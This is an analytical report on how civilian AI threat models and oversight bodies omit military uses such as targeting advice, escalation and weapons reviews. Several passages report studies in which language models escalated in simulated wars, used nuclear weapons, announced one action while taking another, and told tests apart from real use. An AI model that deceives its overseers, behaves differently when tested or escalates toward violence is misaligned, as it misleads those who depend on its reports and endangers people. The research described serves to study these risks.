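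The Pentagon could calculate *w* itself and release only that figure, without publishing its error rates. For a single model, this would reveal the secret, because anyone who knew *e* and *c* could work out *m*. A figure combined from many versions and tasks would reveal much less about any one of them, and civilian assessors could still use it to correct their estimates.

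## What civilian AI threat models leave out

Military failure records can correct a civilian estimate only if the assessment includes the kind of harm involved. Assessors decide which harms to include when they write a *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause harm with a system, by what route, and how badly. The best-known threat models for advanced AI leave out cases where an army uses a model as intended and kills the wrong people.

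### From an actor to a probability

A threat model usually starts with an actor, such as a biology student with a grudge, and traces a route from the actor to the harm. The student might ask a chatbot how to obtain a dangerous virus, grow it, keep it stable and release it. The analyst works out at which of these steps the chatbot would make a difference, then estimates the harm, such as the deaths in an outbreak, and the likelihood of the whole chain of events. The scenario, its likelihood and the harm form one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, which here starts with a person's intentions instead of an equipment failure.

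AI companies tend to work backwards from the harm, because they have to decide what to test. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then define a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model needs for a path to lead to harm. They test each new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. Google concedes that the assessments often involve subjective judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, which must explain how it chose its threat models and how much risk remains after its safeguards.

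A threat model's conclusions depend on which actor it assumes. A government laboratory already has trained staff and equipment, so a chatbot would help it with different steps than it would help a student with. A soldier who asks a model to rank targets has no criminal intent, and any harm would come from an ordinary mistake.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

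Errors in AI targeting would arguably meet the criteria. Armies already use such software, investigators can compare a target list with the people who were there, and death is irreversible. The pace of target selection that Sullivan reports in Gaza suggests that victims could number in the thousands. Novelty is the doubtful criterion, because armies have always hit the wrong people, though never from lists that grew this fast. OpenAI could once have answered that its models had nothing to do with targeting, but that answer is weaker now that analysts on Maven, the Pentagon's data platform, use ChatGPT.

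### Six threat models compared

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks in the 2026 International AI Safety Report under eight headings: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy. They also count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks of similar size, so a company could choose to add escalation between states.

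OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adds manipulation and loss of control and explains how the company meets the EU code and a California law. OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach.

The older framework may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after its Astra model came close to the highest cyber threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

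| Threat model | Armies as users | Targeting errors | Escalation between states | Theft or misuse by states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No heading | No heading, though one covers unreliability in general | No heading | State-linked hackers who use AI |
| UN panel, July 2026 | Outside its mandate | Outside its mandate | Outside its mandate where military | Surveillance and media control, but not weapons |
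| EU Code of Practice | Not among the four risks | Not among the four risks | Not among the four risks | Developers must guard against the attackers they expect |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Only as possible attackers | None | A stated concern about fast weapons research, but no test | Yes, including users with the backing of "top-tier states" |
| Google, version 3.1 | None | None | None | Yes, with the strongest protection for models that automate AI research |
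| OpenAI, version 2 | None | None | None | Tracks cyber capability, whoever the attacker is |

Headings are a crude measure, since a chapter on cyberattacks or reliability can mention armies in passing. Still, none of the six treats targeting errors as a separate risk. The table also shows that they do cover states, mostly as thieves, hackers or censors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for instance, cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated governments more favourably where the state controlled the media more tightly.

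Anthropic comes closest to military questions. One of its four thresholds concerns AI that could replace or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic says fast progress in sensitive fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, it tests only for progress in AI research, where it expects its models to be strongest and finds the effect easier to measure. That is a sensible place to start, but a model could speed up missile design considerably without reaching the threshold as Anthropic measures it.

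Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Its policy lists weapons among the reasons for the threshold, but the company could not tell from the test whether its models had begun to change weapons research.

Another threshold covers AI systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them for. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies and says it may apply "down the line" to systems that governments use. American forces were already running Claude on classified networks when the company published that version in July 2026.

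### Chemical and biological weapons on both sides of the mandate

Under its mandate, the UN panel considers the misuse of chemical and biological technologies "by non-State actors" but leaves out the same misuse where it concerns the military domain. The panel lists misuse by non-State actors among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop and spread engineered organisms, but that nobody understands well how large the danger is or when it might lead to a deliberate pandemic.

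Suppose a general-purpose model can help someone make a known virus spread more easily. If a religious sect uses it to do so, the panel may study the model's answers, the skills the sect still lacked, and when a laboratory supplier could have refused an order. If an army's laboratory does the same, the panel cannot examine the case. Yet the model would give both users much the same answers, so most of what an assessor would want to know is the same in both cases.

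Some cases fit neither of the panel's two phrases, including those involving civilian state agencies. An intelligence service that poisons an exile acts for a state but may not be part of the armed forces. A government can also give a weapon to an armed group, or run its weapons programme through civilian institutes, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

The mandate could also deprive the panel of the best evidence about the part of the risk it does cover. Few non-state groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with germs or chemicals. The best-known, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The sect had also tried to spread anthrax in 1993 but hurt nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Governments, by contrast, ran weapons programmes for decades, and their history shows which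 steps took longest and needed the most experts. That history would be better evidence than the few non-state attempts on whether written advice can replace practical skill.

The panel could probably cite published histories without breaking its mandate. It is less clear whether the panel could ask a government what its weapons scientists had found difficult, although the answer would help the panel estimate the danger from amateurs. As with the accidents in the invented example, the omitted information could change the civilian estimate.

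The panel can defend its emphasis on non-state actors. A chatbot could help a novice a great deal but may add little to a government weapons programme that already employs microbiologists, so it is reasonable to start with novices when measuring how much danger AI adds.

Anthropic's earlier policy weakens this defence. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff evidently believed that a model could help states, not just novices.

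Anthropic's current threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons does not mention states. The company now considers whether a model could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Its example of such a team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, could describe a small state's laboratory as easily as a wealthy sect.

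### Whether germ weapons drew attention from targeting

Critics of the AI industry noticed early that civilian threat models leave out targeting. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal.

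In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model in use in 2024 reached the general threshold, so armies could use existing models without anyone having to report them. An army could also adapt a smaller model to a single military task and stay far below the threshold.

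Other officials wanted to keep developers from publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt this would offer much protection, because attackers can recover training data or copy a model's behaviour by sending many questions through its public interface.

They then examine training data. Developers train commercial models partly on personal information, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. The same information can help an army identify people and find out where they live and whom they know. A rule that restricts data about viruses but not data about people does not address this harm. They conclude that developers may need to remove personal data from their training sets, and that armies may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

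Their main evidence of harm comes from Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A check of a sample had found errors in about 10% of cases, and officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Where's Daddy alerted officers when a marked man had gone home.

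If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, the army wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Threat models need figures like this, but this one rests on sources whom outsiders cannot question. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of these systems is a general-purpose model, but treat them as a precedent. In 2024, their evidence about commercial models consisted largely of sales pitches. One proposal was to use images from DALL-E, OpenAI's picture generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise targets. Primer Technologies, which later sponsored Cheverton's paper, advertised software that would write targeting reports from public sources. Scale AI offered American special forces an "AI ammo factory".

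The Pentagon's use of Claude, and then of ChatGPT and Grok, has since strengthened this part of the argument. Governments have moved away from the separation that Khlaaf and colleagues recommended.

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. The rate for Maven's image-recognition software was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. These results come from narrow software of that period, so they are a poor guide to language models in 2026. But they show that an army can measure such errors and discuss them with a journalist without revealing much about its operations.

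The claim that concern about chemical and biological weapons hid concern about targeting errors is harder to establish. All six assessments in the table cover the first and none covers the second, which fits the claim. But diplomats and legislators excluded military uses from the UN panel and the AI Act for legal and political reasons, and would presumably have done so even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. The claim is more plausible for the companies, since no mandate stopped them from adding targeting to their lists.

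Khlaaf and colleagues also called the risk from biological weapons hypothetical, a description that is harder to defend now. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. An assessor can take that risk seriously and still list the risk from military uses.

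### How much risk is acceptable

A threat model also needs a *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare how AI companies set theirs with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should only calculate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

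Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both jobs and justify low standards by pointing to an arms race with China. They call one result "safety revisionism", in which people keep the terms of safety engineering but change their meaning. In aviation or nuclear power, for example, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system meets an agreed limit in a particular use. General-purpose models have no agreed limit, and their makers cannot list every use.

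The 2025 paper is relevant to civilian assessments because military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards. If a defence ministry accepts a language model that would fail the ministry's usual safety rules, a power company may later cite that approval. The paper gives reasons to expect this, but no case in which it has happened with AI.

Anthropic's policy has since changed in the direction they feared. The earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and most of the stricter standards are now recommendations. Anthropic explains that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google may likewise accept weaker security for a model if rivals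 protect similar models no better, whereas a reactor operator cannot justify weak containment by citing another plant's.

Anthropic's reason is still serious, since a limit that only one developer respects might not reduce the total danger. The company also promises to admit when its models pose a high risk in absolute terms. If a decision depends heavily on comparison with rivals, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic's explanation refers to other developers, not to China, so it only partly fits Khlaaf and Myers West's account.

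Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk is more useful for the military question. Societal risk is the chance of one event that kills many people, and individual risk is the chance that a given person dies in a given year. Someone who lives in the same building as a man on a target list may bear a very high individual risk, even if targeting software reduces total deaths in the war. A company that looks only for catastrophes with thousands of victims will not count that risk.

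### Language models in simulated wars

Escalation between states would be the easiest gap in the table to fill, because researchers can test for it without secret files or a real war. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, copies of one language model ran eight imaginary countries that dealt with each other over 14 turns. Each turn, the countries chose from a fixed list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, which were a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

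All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms even in the neutral situation, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and harmless. Ordinary civilian safety training therefore seems to restrain models in war games too, so an assessor would want to know how much of it remains in the version an army receives.

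People also escalate in games, so human players are a useful comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their choices. Telling a model that the players it simulated were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference.

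In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing, though some reduced the level of violence.

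The result occurred in 20 of 21 games, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the true rate under Payne's rules is probably above 75%. The rules are a bigger source of doubt. Payne told the models that they were leaders in a nuclear crisis and gave them a ladder of nuclear options, whereas an officer would more likely ask a model to summarise reports or compare plans. A model may also treat a simulation as fiction. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes tests of this kind, including civilian ones, harder to interpret.

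The companies' tests for dangerous capabilities would almost certainly have missed this behaviour, because they measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, break into a computer or speed up AI research. A model that can't help with any of these might still recommend a nuclear strike. Tests of a model's character are more likely to catch such behaviour. Anthropic plans systematic assessments of Claude's tendencies, and assessments like these might have picked up the bluffing, since the models in Payne's games often announced one thing and did another.

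Even a tester running war games could easily have missed one of Payne's findings. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a tester who gave it unlimited time would have concluded that it was restrained. A civilian test with a deadline, such as a wage negotiation that had to end by midnight, might have revealed the same change. Researchers could check by running one version of a model through both the war game and the negotiation. If the effect appeared in both, the war game would have uncovered a fault that matters to hospitals and banks.

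Under the UN panel's own principles, evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not the model alone. For a model that advises a military staff, that means testing it with officers in a simulated crisis, which apparently falls outside the panel's mandate.

### What a developer can control

Companies can reply that their frameworks cover what a developer can prevent. A developer can test a model before release, refuse dangerous requests and protect the weights from theft, but it cannot decide whether a strike is lawful. It also often cannot see how a military uses its product. Anthropic, for example, could not see how its product was used on the Pentagon's classified networks.

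The companies have also thought about hostile states in some detail. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5, and a developer at level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Google recommends a strengthened level 2 for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons could not mount a sophisticated theft. It admits that states might want the cyber models, but judges that higher security would hold back innovation too much, partly because defenders can use AI as well. It recommends level 4 for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams at a similar cost.

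Anthropic considers level 4 roughly right for models that could help create new biological weapons and for models that automate research. It has been open about what its protections do not cover. In May 2025, it amended a footnote so that the security standard then in force did not have to stop insiders recruited by a foreign state.

This reply is convincing about theft, but it treats states only as attackers. Governments are also customers, and the developer decides whether to sell to them, on what terms, and what to test before delivery. Companies have made such decisions outside their threat models. The two limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon came from its usage policy, which it keeps separate from its policy on catastrophic risks. On 4 February 2025, the same day it published version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google dropped from its AI principles a pledge not to build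 AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaches international norms.

A company may have good reasons to put its rules for customers and its estimates of danger in separate documents. But Amodei's case against lethal autonomous warfare rested on an estimate of danger. Anthropic could publish that estimate and the tests behind it in its next risk report without seeing any military prompts.

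## Who examines the military uses that are excluded

Excluding military AI from a civilian assessment matters less if another body examines it as closely as regulators examine medical software. *Oversight coverage* is the share of a technology's uses that some body has both the power and the information to examine. Several bodies and rules might cover military uses. Most of the international bodies discuss principles but do not see test results, while the national bodies see more but publish little.

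### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Certain Conventional Weapons Convention. Its latest mandate, from 2024 to 2026, was to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreement "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

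According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that international law requires human control and judgment. But American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in the last 15 hours, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). They removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). By then, the UN had switched off its cameras and campaigners had left the room, according to Tan Jingjing's 2026 summary of the investigation for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Washington and Moscow each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

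Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct later how a system reached its result. An army required to ensure traceability would have to keep records, which an investigator could request after a mistaken strike.

The review conference of November 2026 then had to decide what to do with the report. By midweek, 98 governments supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened in closed sessions that ran into early Saturday. A plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 became a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia refused the word "negotiate" and a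 reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American and Russian opposition.

Russia says that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Other states could take the subject to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would probably not bind the largest military powers.

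Even a binding protocol would not have created an examiner, because the convention has no inspectors. The experts discuss kinds of weapon rather than particular products. The closest thing to an examination in the 2026 programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was a set of workshops where delegates applied the laws of war to hypothetical scenarios.

The subject is also narrow. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, describes these weapons much as SIPRI does, as systems that engage targets themselves. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people who decide. It doesn't fire anything, so it falls outside this description however quickly an officer approves its recommendations.

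### Talks and summits on the rest of military AI

In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly requested informal exchanges on military AI, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first held under UN auspices. Speakers discussed decision-support systems, including Maven, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment and so raise the risk of civilian deaths and unintended escalation.

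Klare classes Maven as an automatic targeting system and lists decision-support software separately. Others would call Maven decision support, since analysts use it to choose targets. Different rules apply to each category, and governments have not agreed on the boundary between them.

The participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information, but agreed on none. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States did not attend. South Korea's ambassador asked governments to think about next steps before the General Assembly met that autumn. Such a meeting can publicize a military AI problem, but its delegates have no right to ask an army for its error rates.

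The Netherlands and South Korea also began a series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Governments endorse the results voluntarily. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The first summit also set up the commission that wrote *Responsible by Design*. Its members could only advise and had no right to inspect anything.

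An earlier American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, is more specific about records. The declaration, which Washington launched in 2023 and dozens of states endorsed, calls for design procedures and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. It doesn't give outside auditors this access, but if armies followed it, they would already have the records from which to prepare the redacted incident reports discussed earlier.

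### Lawyers who review new weapons

National weapons reviews are the closest thing to an international duty to examine particular systems. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

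To judge whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, a reviewer needs to know how often it confuses them, so a thorough review should produce the figures that civilian assessors lack. However, the treaty does not require a state to publish its review or disclose that it carried one out. Researchers know of a regular review procedure in only a minority of the states that have joined the treaty.

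AI makes these legal reviews harder partly because the software changes after the lawyers have finished. When the Pentagon moved Maven's users from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok in 2026, the platform kept its name, but its users were relying on models with different faults. A careful lawyer would conduct a new review after such a change, though one in a hurry might treat it as a routine update.

It is also unclear what the phrase "means or method of warfare" covers. It arguably includes a program that ranks people for attack, because the program's output determines who dies. A government could also argue that the program is like a map or a spreadsheet, which lawyers do not review as weapons. The protocol's drafters could not have settled this in 1977, and states still apply the article in different ways.

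### The Pentagon's directive and its testers

The United States has the most detailed published rules. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Few civilian products need two approvals at that level. The directive's exclusions include autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover software that only advises.

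In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Tan reports that the government had not published a new version by late September. Meanwhile the Pentagon is expanding what the directive governs. Defense Secretary Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were already working to a timetable for it.

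Under the June memorandum, agencies must test AI systems for reliability and security, and commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. Officials must also write a policy for AI in national security systems that is as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies. They must draft standard testing methods as well, which they may publish "where appropriate". If they publish those methods, civilian assessors will be able to run comparable tests on commercial models.

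EPIC, an American privacy group, criticizes the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum cancelled its 2024 predecessor, issued by President Biden, and guidance directing agencies to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact AI uses. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that accountability now lies with the military chain of command, not external regulators.

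The Pentagon also has a testing office whose independence Congress protects. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post created in 1983, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress and publishes an annual account of how major weapons perform. A large programme cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The office has criticised expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, for years.

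In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. He may have been right about some of the duplication. The office's power also depends on which programmes are on its oversight list, and a language model that the Pentagon rents through a cloud contract may never appear there. Such a model also has no production stage for the office to delay, as a fighter jet does.

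### What legislators and auditors have learned

Legislators can examine anything they are prepared to ask about and pay for. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changes to Directive 3000.09. Members of those committees may therefore already know more about the revision than the public does. But this reporting duty, too, covers weapons and leaves out the software that proposes targets.

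The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, can trace spending in classified programmes. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. This finding is useful evidence about management, but a civilian assessor cannot learn from it how often a model was wrong. Auditors would have to examine outputs as well as contracts to measure that.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems. It urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. The committee depended on witnesses and on what the defence ministry chose to tell it.

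A Dutch case shows how long that dependence can delay a full account. In June 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija set off explosions that killed at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament that month that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes. Journalists established the Dutch role in 2019, and an independent commission published its findings in January 2025. No AI chose the target, but if parliament had to wait almost ten years for a full account of such a large explosion, it is unlikely to notice when a program adds the wrong man to a target list.

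### One model in a hospital, a police force and an army

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and the model sometimes merges the records of two people with similar names. Three customers build it into their software. A hospital uses it to summarise medical files and rank patients by urgency, a police force uses it to compile profiles of suspects, and an army uses it to recommend people and buildings to attack.

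In the hospital, the error attributes one patient's allergies to another. Software that helps to decide treatment usually counts as a medical device, so an independent body must normally assess it before it is sold. If the mistake seriously injures a patient, the maker must report it to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient dies. Reporting is far from perfect in practice, because busy staff may blame a tired colleague instead of the software, but when a report does arrive, the authority can order the product off the market.

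In the police force, the error attaches a stranger's conviction to an innocent man. The data protection authority can investigate and forbid the processing. If the case reaches court, a defence lawyer may find the mistake because the man has good reason to say that the conviction isn't his. The AI Act will add duties for such software, although the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027. The police will register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and they may withhold sensitive operational data when they report on a system's performance to its supplier.

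In the army, the error adds a neighbour's telephone to a militant's file. The ministry's testers and lawyers may examine the program, and so may a parliamentary committee or an auditor with clearance. The neighbour never learns that he is in a file, so he cannot complain. If a strike kills him, the officers who planned it may record him as a militant, and then nobody counts the death as a failure.

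| | Hospital | Police force | Army decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may examine it | Device assessors and health authority | Data protection authority, courts | Ministry's own testers and lawyers; cleared legislators and auditors |
| Who learns of a failure | Staff, maker, authority, often the patient | Police, sometimes the suspect and his lawyer | The unit, if it notices |
| Who can stop it | Authority, hospital, maker | Authority, court, police | Commander, minister, or parliament through the budget |
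| What the public sees | Safety notices and recalls | Court judgments and regulators' decisions | Usually nothing |

The EU can still regulate the model itself because the company also sells it to civilians. The Commission can test it and, in serious cases, restrict its sale. If Commission staff knew about the merged names, they could demand a correction that would benefit all three customers. But they would learn of the fault only from the hospital and the police, so they might not hear of it if it appears mainly in intercepted messages or transliterated Arabic names, the material an army uses most.

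An American company could not simply switch off the army's version either. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure through contracts or other means that no supplier can disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes military sense because a commander cannot plan around software that a supplier might shut off in battle. It also means that a supplier who finds a dangerous fault needs the government's consent before repairing it.

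### What falls between the bodies

The next table sets the bodies against the two kinds of system. "Advice" stands for software that recommends targets to people.

| Body or rule | Autonomous weapons | Advice | Sees failure records? | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva expert group | Writes elements of rules | Outside its subject | No | No |
| UN exchanges of June 2026 | Discussed | Discussed | No | No |
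| Responsible-AI summits | Voluntary principles | Voluntary principles | No | No |
| National weapons reviews | Yes, where a state conducts them | Depends on the state | Test results, if the developers supply them | Yes, if the lawyers find it unlawful |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes | No | Test results | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Pentagon testing office | Programmes on its list | Programmes on its list | Yes | It can delay full production |
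| Legislatures and auditors | On request | On request | What the ministry provides | Yes, by withholding money |

AI targeting advice gets the least scrutiny, although armies already use it widely. Bruun and colleagues report that many of the governments that answered the UN secretary-general's questions on military AI in 2025 said the risks were particularly present where AI supports decisions to use force. States also proposed 11 priorities for future talks, including systems that directly support combat. Governments evidently recognise the gap but have not assigned anyone to fill it.

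It is not clear who should receive reports of failures. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analyzing malfunctions, but the published text never uses the term again. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, which may contain reporting duties. Even if it does, the reports will probably stay inside the national security agencies, so the hospital's regulator will not learn that soldiers saw the model merge two names.

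The other gap is in suppliers' own testing. A company knows its model better than any customer does and can test it on simulated military tasks before delivery, but no rule described here requires it to do so or to publish the results.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might narrow this gap a little. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

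These commitments concern how the companies run themselves, so the accord does not give an auditor access to the Pentagon's use of a model. An auditor hired by a company can normally see what the company sees, which could include the tests it ran before delivering a military version, the safeguards it removed, and its recorded reasons for removing them. The standards determine whether auditors must look at any of this, and the companies' defence customers may object that the material is secret. A government that wanted the accord to reach military uses could arrange for auditors with security clearances to check those tests and report only whether the company had done them properly.

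### Whether military law is stricter

Defenders of the exclusion reply that critics undervalue military discipline. A hospital manager who buys bad software risks a fine or a lawsuit, whereas a soldier who kills unlawfully can go to prison. A superior who knew or should have known about the crime and did nothing to prevent or punish it can also go to prison, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Armed forces also train and rehearse more than most civilian organisations, and the rules for autonomous weapons involve more senior people than a hospital's software purchase does.

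Command responsibility is a strong reply when somebody has committed a crime, but software errors seldom involve one. An officer who honestly relies on a mistaken recommendation has usually committed no war crime, so his commander has no crime to prevent or punish. Command responsibility can deter recklessness, such as approving names without reading them, but it does not measure how often a tool is wrong.

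The American response to two mistaken attacks supports that distinction. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. Investigators found that the aircraft's sensors had pointed the crew to an empty field and that some of its communications had failed, and that the crew then mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 people, charged none of them with a crime and published a long, redacted report. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials defended it until journalists showed that the target was an aid worker. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of law, and nobody was punished.

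The Kunduz report gives the public better evidence about a chain of technical and human errors than is available for many civilian accidents, so the defenders have a point about what military investigators can do. But both inquiries followed deaths that the outside world had noticed. An error rate depends just as much on the mistakes nobody noticed and the times the system was right.

Defenders can also argue that the September deletions in Geneva don't show that armies are careless. A government might apply a safeguard at home but refuse to accept it as an international duty, because other states would then judge its compliance. Türkiye made a similar point when it told the meeting that the report's references to control and judgment set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. Tan reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some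 that American diplomats helped remove, including checks that rely on human judgment.

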